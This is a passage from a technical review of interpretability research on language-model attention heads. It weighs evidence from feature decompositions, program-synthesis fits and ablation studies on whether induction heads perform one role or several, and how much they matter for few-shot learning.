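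Rhyme matching counts as "other work" under the literal definition of induction, because "gleam" has not occurred before. But the head still finds a place that resembles the current one and predicts what came next there, so "looser induction" seems a better description than "second function". The evidence comes from analyzing attention and features on a few examples. Luger and colleagues do not report how removing the head affects the model's rhymes.

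Their clearest example of a head with several jobs is not an induction head. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had identified it as one of the heads that measure the width of a line by counting characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found it doing three things:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Line width | Attends from a line break to the previous line break |
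| Years | Attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens |
| Split words | Attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" |

None of these involves attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The first is closer to what a duplicate token head does, since it links a token to an earlier copy of itself. The head is a useful comparison because its roles are easier to tell apart than those of head 1.4.

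As a check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the few directions of greatest variation. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because directions with a lot of variation may not affect what the head does. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples they looked at. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original head, but nobody has done this.

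Even in this case, the description was incomplete. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature analysis suggested that the head would handle them all. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the features had suggested a cut-off. A description of a head, including "induction", can fit every example someone has looked at and still be wrong about untested ones.

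Attention patterns can also mislead about what a head detects. Luger and colleagues studied another head that seems to attend between things that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text the pattern was harder to see. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

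A survey that labels attention by tokens alone would have classified the attention from "Ivory" to "a" as unknown. Some of head 1.4's unclassified rows may also have explanations that the tokens alone don't reveal, so a large share of unknown rows is not good evidence that the head has many roles.

### Surveys of open models

No comparable count seems to exist for the induction-scoring heads in any recent open model. Some newer studies cover many heads at once, but each omits something needed for such a count.

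In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) apply the idea behind Scherlis's test on a larger scale. They had another language model write Python programs to imitate the attention of every head in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-3B and BERT on short, simple stories. To score a program, they compare its attention weight with the head's for each pair of tokens, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect imitation scores 100%. The best program for each head scored 69% on average for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two.

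A program may get a high score of this kind without capturing induction. Many of the best programs attend mainly to the first token, and induction heads often do the same when there is nothing to repeat. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 90% of positions and to an induction target at the other 10%. A program that always attends to the first token matches the head exactly at 90% of positions and attends to a different token at the rest, so its score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.1), or 82%. That is above the average for Llama-3.2-3B, yet the program would miss every instance of induction. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their broad categories can hide such differences, and that some heads attend mainly to the first token but "occasionally implement some other function".

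Their replacement test is a better guide to whether a program captures what matters. When they replaced 30–40% of heads with programs, starting with the best fits, the models did not do significantly worse on question-answering tests. But deleting the same heads also made almost no difference until they had removed about half of the heads in GPT-2 small or a third in TinyLlama. So for many of these heads, the tests were not sensitive enough to distinguish a good explanation from no explanation. None of the six benchmarks they used is designed to test literal repetition.

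Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) use a different measure in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They average a head's attention from each kind of token to every other kind over a large body of text, then use these averages to predict the head's output. A difference between the actual and predicted output suggests that the head is responding to the particular text. When they ranked heads by their average difference over a large body of text, heads that earlier studies had linked to in-context learning clustered at the top. The ranking also picked out heads that track position or content. In controlled tests with induction prompts and with prompts that contain solved examples, the difference tended to be larger when the prompt required more in-context computation.

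The ranking suggests that the top heads respond to the particular text more than most heads do, but it does not show how much of that response is induction. A head with a small difference can still be doing something useful. For example, if a head always links the two halves of a split word, the average already includes that pattern, so the difference will be small. An average over natural text could also hide behavior that is important but rare.

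Adler and colleagues also found that, early in training, replacing attention with its averages had almost no effect on the performance of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The replacement began to hurt performance around the time that induction appears. This fits the view that induction is among the first ways models use the specific text they are given, but it does not show which heads do so or what else those heads do.

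Some heads in current small models have more than one use. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested the effect of forcing a head to put nearly all its attention on a chosen relation between words. It found heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B that helped with different relations, language directions and translation problems. The study did not choose heads by induction score. Also, forcing attention onto a word shows what a head could contribute, which may differ from what it normally does.

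Researchers also disagree about whether heads become more specialized as models grow. Hayes and colleagues suggest that each head can take on a narrower role when more heads are available, which would explain why their programs fit larger models better. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, claims that each head performs more functions in larger models. Neither claim has much support yet. The better fits could simply mean that more of the heads in larger models attend to the first token, and the review's example of a head with several functions, head 1.4, comes from a model with only four layers.

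A proper survey is now possible because Luger and colleagues have published a version of HeadVis that covers every head in Gemma 3 1B. Anyone can use it to look up the heads that score as induction heads and see where they attend on ordinary text. Determining how much of these heads' work is induction also requires ablations at the positions where each behaviour occurs.

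## Feature decomposition: several unrelated roles or one broad role

Labelling heads by the tokens they attend to can make one role look like several, or hide a role. Another approach is to break each head's output into features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and judged at least 90% of them polysemantic. The survey does not support the conclusion that nine in ten induction-scoring heads have a second role, partly because of how it sampled each head's output and partly because deciding that two features are unrelated takes judgment.

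### How an autoencoder credits features to heads

Before a head multiplies by its output matrix, it holds a weighted average of value vectors. Kissane and colleagues joined these averages end to end for the 12 heads in a layer, which gives one long vector z. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild z from a few features:

z ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i, summing over all features i.

Here d_i is a fixed direction of length 1 that represents feature i, f_i is how active that feature is at the current position, and b is a constant. Most features are inactive at any one position. In the layer 5 autoencoder, about 20 of the 49,152 features are active.

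Because z lists the heads in order, each direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. The credit that head k gets for feature i is the length of its slice as a share of the total:

credit(i, k) = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ ‖d_i,j‖, summing over all heads j in the layer.

Suppose only two heads have nonzero slices, with lengths 0.8 and 0.6. The first gets 0.8 / 1.4, or 57% of the credit, and the second gets 43%. If only one head writes a feature, it gets 100%.

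These credits agree with earlier work on several heads. Head 3.0 stands out in features for duplicated tokens, head 10.7 in features that suppress an earlier token, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 in features that predict a name. But the credit comes only from the autoencoder's weights, so it doesn't reflect how often a feature is active or how much it matters to the model's predictions. A very rare feature can therefore rank above a common one.

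### Ten features per head

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features for which that head had the most credit. He looked at the texts in which each feature was most active and the tokens it promoted, then judged whether the ten features belonged together.

| Judgement | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| All but one or two related | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
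| Polysemantic | 118 |

The 90% figure includes every head outside the first row. If the eight heads with minor exceptions count as having one role, it falls to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to refute the claim that a head has a single role, while ten related features are only weak evidence for it. The second point is clearly right, because if a tenth of a head's features served a second role, ten features drawn at random would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Most of the autoencoders have 24,576 features, or roughly 2,000 per head, so ten is a very small sample.

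A different annotator could have classed fewer than 90% of heads as polysemantic, partly because it can be unclear whether a head's features are unrelated or belong to one broad role. All ten features of head 5.10, for example, track the topic of the text and promote words that fit it. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the paper acknowledges that it could equally be a general "context" head with one role. Some features may also be products of the autoencoder rather than the model, and a meaningless feature could make a head with one role look polysemantic. In a sample of 30 features per layer, two raters found a clear explanation for 80% in layer 5 and 60% in layer 8.

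The survey also counts every role equally, no matter how rarely the head performs it. A head that does almost nothing but induction would still fall outside the first row if one of its ten features was for something else and was rarely active.

Induction heads may be more likely than other heads to have only one role, so the headline figure may not hold for them, though the method could also make them look that way. The paper's list of notable heads marks 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 as possibly having a single role and describes all three as induction heads, though it calls 7.2 "non-standard". It also marks name mover 9.9, which it describes as "copying, usually names, with some induction". It does not mark heads 5.1 and 5.5.

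### Digits and web links in head 10.2

Head 10.2 seemed to have two very different roles. Some of its top features promoted a digit that had appeared earlier in the text, like the second "8" in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". Others promoted the random-looking characters at the end of Twitter picture links.

To check this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues wrote artificial prompts for each job and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets of prompts, ablating head 10.2 affected the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

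This is good evidence that head 10.2 contributes to both tasks, and it is hard to think of a single description that covers copied digits and random link characters without covering nearly everything. But if removing the head does unusual damage on most kinds of text, it would rank first on many tasks. A third set of prompts, unrelated to either task, could have ruled that out.

The digit copying may itself be induction. In the "Image" example, "8" follows the first slash, so at the second slash an induction head would predict "8" again. If head 10.2 copies the digit this way, it combines induction with other work. The ablation shows that the head matters for the digit, but not how the head finds it.

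### Long prefixes and short prefixes

Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, which seem to differ in how much matching text they need. When Kissane and colleagues compared the heads' top features, they noticed that those of 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as in A B C … A B. They called this long-prefix induction. Head 5.5 seemed to need only one matching token. They then tested this idea in four ways without using the autoencoder.

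The first test used random strings with a controlled number of matching tokens. Head 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

Next they found long matches in the model's training text and replaced one token, so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. This is the most convincing of the four tests because it changes only one token in otherwise natural text.

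The other two tests gave consistent results. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token rose sharply as the match got longer, while head 5.5's stayed about the same. In a random sample of training text, when head 5.1 attended strongly to something other than the start of the text, it was mostly performing long-prefix induction, while head 5.5 was mostly performing ordinary induction.

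The usual repeated-random-token test hides this difference. In an exact copy of a random string, every token after the first ends a match of at least two tokens, so a head that needs a long match has one almost everywhere. In IOI sentences, the words before the two mentions of "John" differ, so only the name matches. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues found head 5.5 in the IOI circuit but not head 5.1, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

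The term "induction head" describes head 5.1's role too coarsely, but these findings do not give the head a second role. Induction heads also do not always divide the work this way. Kissane and colleagues note that an earlier study of a two-layer model found long-prefix matching in both of the model's induction heads.

### What the IOI position signal contains

In the IOI circuit, heads 5.5 and 6.9 help mark the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues expected this position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the name, and Kissane and colleagues examined the signal directly with their autoencoders.

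At the second "John", hundreds of layer 5 features were active on at least some prompts. The researchers removed them one at a time, and only three removals lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Those three features all seemed to encode where a repeated token had first appeared relative to "and". Two mattered when the first "John" came before "and" ("When John and Mary went"), and the third when it came after ("When Mary and John went"). The same three stood out when the researchers patched only what reached the values of the S-inhibition heads. They found similar features in layers 3 and 6, which contain duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 6.9.

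A test of this reading replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from altered sentences. The results are on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when that output is set to zero.

| Change to the sentence that supplies the output | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions | 93% |
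| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The first row is strong evidence against distance as the signal, because the extra text changed the distance but barely reduced the effect. The other rows show that "and" matters a great deal, but they do not establish the paper's hypothesis that it is the whole signal, since a third or more of the effect usually remains without it. "Plus" may work better than the rest because it means nearly the same thing as "and", which would suggest that the model uses a broader notion of joining two items.

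Ordinary induction could supply this signal when "John" comes first, because the next token is then "and", so head 5.5 may not need a second role in those sentences. Copying alone is a harder explanation for "When Mary and John went". There, an induction head attends to "went", and copying that word would not indicate that "and" came before "John". The head would have to read something else that earlier layers had written at that position, or another head in the layer would have to supply the signal.

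The same analysis suggests that the label "S-inhibition" is also too narrow. Kissane and colleagues followed one route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. When "John" comes after "and", the signal along this route makes head 9.9 attend less to "John", as the label implies. When "John" comes first, the signal makes head 9.9 attend more to "Mary", the name after "and". Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. Head 8.6 seems to inhibit the wrong name and boost the right one, but it may do both by a single rule about the name after "and".

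### A second role or a poor description

In a forum exchange, a researcher suggested that the induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also do an unspecified amount of work unrelated to induction. Christopher Olah, who co-wrote the paper, moderately disagreed. He imagined someone who describes a neuron as a golden retriever detector and later discovers that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. In this example, the neuron always had a single role, which the person had described incorrectly.

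He thinks much of the evidence that people cite against induction heads is of this kind. Finding that a head matches several preceding tokens improves the description of what it does without revealing an unrelated job. He adds that the 2021 paper had already mentioned induction heads that match more than one token. His argument fits head 5.1 well, but it does not fit head 10.2 unless someone can identify what digits and links have in common.

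Olah believes that most induction heads are primarily induction heads because he has looked informally at how they behave on many random pieces of text, and he does not claim to have done so rigorously. He also thinks it "perfectly possible" that they are slightly polysemantic, with one strong main role. In his view, that would be good enough for much research on circuits, because the minor roles would interfere only mildly. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a head does enough other work to matter, since both sides could accept that it does some.

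In another comment he describes his own failed attempt to explain how language models do arithmetic by studying them only on arithmetic. He found a neat partial account, but on ordinary text the components he had identified did other things, often as their main function. His confidence in induction heads therefore shouldn't extend to heads that researchers have studied on only one task.

One broad role can also look like several unrelated ones when the observer lacks the concept that unites them. A comment under the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little physics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. Judgements like those in the GPT-2 small survey are open to the same error, because annotators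 can group features only under concepts they already have.

### The answer-selection head

The question can be hard to answer in practice. Earlier work had found that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. But when Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine it on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, rather than separate groups like those of the line-width head.

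The absence of clusters is only weak evidence of a single role, so Luger and colleagues broke individual cases down into features. In a multiple-choice question, the head matches a query feature that represents being about to answer to a key feature that represents the correct option, then copies the label. It does something similar in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. In all three cases, the model has marked some earlier content as relevant and is about to repeat it. The head's output works much as it does in induction, copying what is stored at the attended token.

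The cases share a pattern but have different features. The query feature for multiple choice, for example, never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could have one general role or several separate ones that happen to look alike.

Luger and colleagues therefore looked for features that the head treats as similar. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and searched for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, in a wider range of contexts. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together. The same was true of the head's queries. When they ran the same search for the line-width head's behaviour on years, the nearest features were all about years.

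This test is better than asking whether a person finds two features similar, because it uses the head's weights. If the head maps two features to nearly the same key, it cannot easily respond to one and ignore the other, even if a person would consider them unrelated. Luger and colleagues conclude that the head is probably monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and lack a description of what the head does that is precise enough for an example to contradict.

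### How to tell a broad role from several narrow ones

A broad description such as "uses earlier text to predict the next token" is easy to write but may explain nothing, since it covers most heads. To count as one role, a description must exclude some cases, including positions where the head should do nothing. Luger and colleagues suggest writing such a description for the answer-selection head and having a person or another model check every example in a large dataset against it. A single rule that predicts the head's attention on new text would be strong evidence for a single role. If the rule fails, scattered errors at its edges suggest that it is imprecise, while a large group of failures that follow a different rule suggests a second role.

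Another proposal is to rebuild the line-width head from three simpler ones. Success would not by itself show that the head has several unrelated roles, because one could also split an ordinary induction head into one that copies nouns and one that copies everything else. To count as separate roles, the parts would have to be simpler than the whole or use different directions in the head's queries and keys.

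A further test would be to damage one supposed role and measure the effect on the other. If head 10.2 finds digits and link characters through the same query and key directions, erasing the directions it needs for digits should also impair its link behaviour. If the link behaviour is unaffected, the two roles are separate for the purposes of ablation. For an induction-scoring head, the test would be to erase what it uses to match repeated tokens and measure whether its other supposed role survives.

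### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

A neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. The essay gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers. It can do so with the identity

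xy = (x + y)² / 4 − (x − y)² / 4.

Some neurons will then respond to x + y. There is no superposition, because there are only two quantities and two dimensions. A change of axes would separate the quantities completely, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. But an observer who varies x and y separately will see such a neuron react to both and may conclude that it does two jobs.

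Attention heads can be polysemantic without superposition in a way that neurons cannot. A neuron writes to the residual stream in one fixed direction and can vary only the amount. If it is active for both poetry and dice, later components receive the same signal in both cases and need input from other neurons to distinguish them. A head's output has many dimensions, so, as Luger and colleagues point out, the head can write information about one thing in one direction and about something unrelated in another, and later components can read either from that head alone.

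Luger and colleagues add that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, "by definition". The multiplication example seems to contradict this, but they count any case where several neurons are needed to separate the meanings as superposition, while the essay's definition requires more features than dimensions. The point about heads holds under either definition.

Superposition can still affect heads, since a head may have more roles than its output has room for, or the model may spread one role over several heads. Kissane and colleagues found a possible example of a role spread this way in a two-layer model, where several heads contribute to a feature for being inside a question that begins with "Which". But as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of superposition in the heads of a real language model, and they have not determined whether the line-width head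 involves it.

The distinction affects whether researchers can remove one of two roles from an induction-scoring head without damaging anything else. They could in principle do so if each role has its own directions. If the roles overlap, or if other heads share them, any removal will damage something else.

### Why copying becomes hundreds of features

Luger and colleagues compare three methods for breaking an attention layer into simpler units. The methods get their attention patterns in different ways, but each learns a large set of features, uses only a few at a time, and gives each feature one output direction.

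| Method | Where the attention comes from |
|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | The model computes attention as usual, and the autoencoder breaks down the result |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features mix the model's own attention patterns, which stay fixed |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Groups of features share new query and key circuits, which the method learns |

One output direction per feature is an advantage when a head has several roles that write in different directions, because each can get features of its own. It can also reunite a role that the model has spread over several heads, since their combined output still points in one direction. But it suits copying badly. A unit of this kind reads one direction r and writes one direction w:

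output = (r · x) w.

A unit that reads one direction r and writes one direction w can detect "board" and promote "board", but copying "lamp" needs a different r and a different w. In a language with three tokens, perfect copying would be a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which takes three such units even though "repeat what you see" is a single rule. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens.

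Kissane and colleagues found a feature in the two-layer model that is active when induction predicts "board". Almost nothing else activates it strongly. In repeated random text, it is inactive on other tokens. It is also inactive after "fingernails on a chalk", where "board" is the obvious next word but has not occurred before, but it becomes active if "chalkboard" appears earlier in the sentence. Induction head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variation in the feature's activity.

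They then looked for more features like it and found 586 for which head 1.6 had at least 60% of the credit. Of these, 450 passed a rough test for induction on their own favoured token, compared with 3 of 500 features for which the head had little of the credit. So one head with one recognisable role produced hundreds of features. The autoencoder had only about 16,000 features, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a wider autoencoder might have found many more.

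Counting a head's features is therefore not a reliable way to count its roles, and grouping them by eye, as the survey of GPT-2 small did, again requires deciding which ones are related. For induction heads, splitting one role into many features may also bias the sample. If a head has hundreds of induction features that it writes almost alone, these can fill all ten places in the ranking and leave no room for its other roles. Head 6.9 may look purely inductive for this reason. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a head's most salient role may hide the others. One remedy would be to exclude the induction features and examine the rest, giving more weight to those the head writes often on ordinary text.

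## Ablation experiments that remove heads by their induction score

Much of the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models comes from removing many heads at once. Researchers rank a model's heads by induction score, ablate the top few percent, and measure how much worse the model does on few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples followed by a new case. Olsson and colleagues saw a link between induction and few-shot learning because repeating an arbitrary sequence from the context is itself a simple kind of few-shot learning. But the score measures only attention on random strings, so some high-scoring heads may matter for few-shot learning for reasons other than induction.

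### Removing the top 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reported an early positive result in large models. They studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored each head on 50 random tokens repeated four times, then removed the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from a varied sample of English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so differences between layers could not explain the result.

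The main tasks were artificial. In one, the model labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") is "Bar". The labels are unrelated to the content, so the model has to learn them from the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt, or twenty for the version with four labels.

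| Model and task | Full model | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% | Top 3%, induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
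| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

Random guessing would score 50%, or 25% with four labels. In every row, removing induction-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing random ones, but the size of the drop depended on the task. On alternating letters, removing the first ten or so heads caused most of the drop in Llama-3-8B. On word pairs with two labels, the same model's performance hardly dropped until 3% of heads were removed.

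Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much the model gained on seven standard language tasks from ten examples in the prompt, compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads by induction score cut this gain by 63.8% on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film reviews the cut was 113%, which means the model did worse with examples than without them. One exception in Llama-3-8B was hate-speech detection, where removing induction-scoring heads did not reduce the gain clearly more than removing random heads.

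The last column of the table comes from a test of whether induction itself was responsible. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked the attention that induction would produce, from each token to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. A fruit, for example, could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. Accuracy again fell a long way. In InternLM2-20B it fell further than when they removed the heads, possibly because a blocked head attends elsewhere and produces misleading output, whereas mean ablation replaces its output with something neutral.

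Blocking only a head's induction attention gives better evidence for induction than removing the whole head, because it leaves the head's other attention intact. But the block also stops attention from the final colon to the labels of earlier examples. On the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention only to labels, line breaks and colons. A head might use the earlier labels to identify the task without copying them, and the block would prevent that too. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified the heads by behaviour alone and that their experiments cannot show whether other mechanisms also support few-shot learning.

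### Heads that carry the task

Some heads do seem to read the examples in this way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, and used tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. For each head and task, they proceeded as follows:

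1. They averaged the head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for the task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They inserted the average output into a run on the shuffled prompt and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

In symbols, with P for the probability of the right answer on a shuffled prompt:

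effect of a head = P(with the average output inserted) − P(with nothing inserted).

Averaged over 18 tasks, the strongest head in GPT-J had an effect of about 0.053. Todd and colleagues then took the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for a task. They call the sum a function vector. The heads that supply it are function-vector heads. Adding the vector to runs with no examples in the prompt raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

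On few-shot prompts, these ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. Todd and colleagues therefore computed induction scores for all the heads in GPT-J. Three of the ten scored fairly high: 12.10 (0.56), 8.1 (0.49) and 24.6 (0.31). Others among the ten did not show the induction pattern on random strings, and some heads with high induction scores had little effect on the tasks.

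The experiment inserts a head's output without removing anything, so it shows what the three heads can contribute, not how much GPT-J depends on them. But it does raise a problem for ablations based on induction scores, because removing the top-scoring heads in GPT-J would probably also remove some heads that carry the task. Any drop in few-shot accuracy could then come from losing either function.

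### Excluding the overlap before removing heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, designed their ablations to deal with this problem. They studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B). They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score was averaged over 1,000 strings, each made of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of those tokens. The function-vector score was the effect that Todd and colleagues had defined, averaged over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

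They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the twelve models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5–15%. The lack of overlap is not very informative for the smallest models, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia-70m is a single head. It is more informative in a model with 1,024 heads, where each group has about 20. If the scores were unrelated, two such groups would share 0.4 heads on average, so even one or two shared heads would be more than expected by chance.

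The scores were related despite the small overlap. In most models, the top function-vector heads were on average at about the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. The overlap can still be small because a 2% cut-off is strict. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks between about 50th and 100th, which is outside the top 20.

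Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, using mean ablation, and compared the result with removing random heads. They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt, so that a head would not appear important only because it was selected on the same task. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's gave similar results.

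They ran each ablation in two ways. In the simple version, they removed the heads that ranked highest on one score. In the version with exclusion, they skipped any head in the top 2% on the other score and removed the next-highest head instead. They also used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and called it the token-loss difference.

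| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top induction heads, no exclusion | Falls more than with random heads but less than with function-vector heads | Not the main comparison |
| Induction heads, keeping top function-vector heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, falls about as much as with random heads | In models above 345 million parameters, falls more than with function-vector heads |
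| Function-vector heads, keeping top induction heads | Falls substantially, with a wider gap in larger models | Falls less than with induction heads, though the gap narrows in larger models |

Yin and Steinhardt plot these effects as curves for each model and don't give a table of exact sizes. Without exclusion, the damage from the two ablations became similar as more heads were removed. The two sets of removed heads also overlapped more, which is why exclusion was necessary. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

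They conclude that most of the few-shot loss from removing induction heads comes from heads that score highly on both measures. The experiment supports this, but if a head both carries the task and performs induction, excluding it from the ablation preserves both functions. The result therefore shows that the shared heads matter, but not which of their functions is responsible.

Stronger evidence comes from the reverse ablation, in which removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still had a large effect. Yin and Steinhardt call such heads "monosemantic", which seems too strong, because their rule counts a head at the 95th percentile of induction scores as a non-induction head even though it may still do some induction. A stricter test would remove only function-vector heads with induction scores near zero.

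Removing heads that normally help may also have little effect on accuracy if other heads can do the same work or if self-repair makes up for the loss. The exclusion experiment shows most clearly that larger models can perform these few-shot tasks reasonably well without most of their top induction-scoring heads, as long as the top function-vector heads remain.

### Why the two ablation studies disagree

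Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with few-shot learning. Some studies measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, some used only small models, and none controlled for the correlation between induction scores and function-vector scores. Only the third reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Crosbie and Shutova's raw result agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations without exclusion, where induction heads mattered more than random heads.

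The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the right answer always appears several times in the prompt, so copying the label from a similar example works well. In tasks such as antonyms or capitals, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so copying can't produce it. Yin and Steinhardt included some tasks in which the answer is in the prompt, but their main results average over all 19 tasks. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments without removing the top function-vector heads would show how much of the loss depends on the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

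Two recent studies show how much the selection rule and the task can vary. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ranks heads within each layer and zeroes the top 2% in each, with an equal number of random heads as a control. Ranking by layer spreads the ablation across the network, so it may include heads that do little induction, from layers where no head does much. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removes up to 100 induction-scoring or random heads from models in four families and measures recall of the next item in a list. That task is close to what the induction score measures, so worse recall would be weak evidence about few-shot learning in general.

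### Replications and complications from 2026

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison in three models: a baseline, a "grown" model that gains layers during training, and a "looped" model that applies the same layers more than once. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt's pattern therefore extends beyond their twelve models.

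Induction heads still mattered for few-shot performance in the new models. In large ablations, removing induction heads with exclusion hurt the grown and looped models more than it hurt the baseline, on both measures. How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads may therefore vary with how a model is built and trained, even when size is not the main difference.

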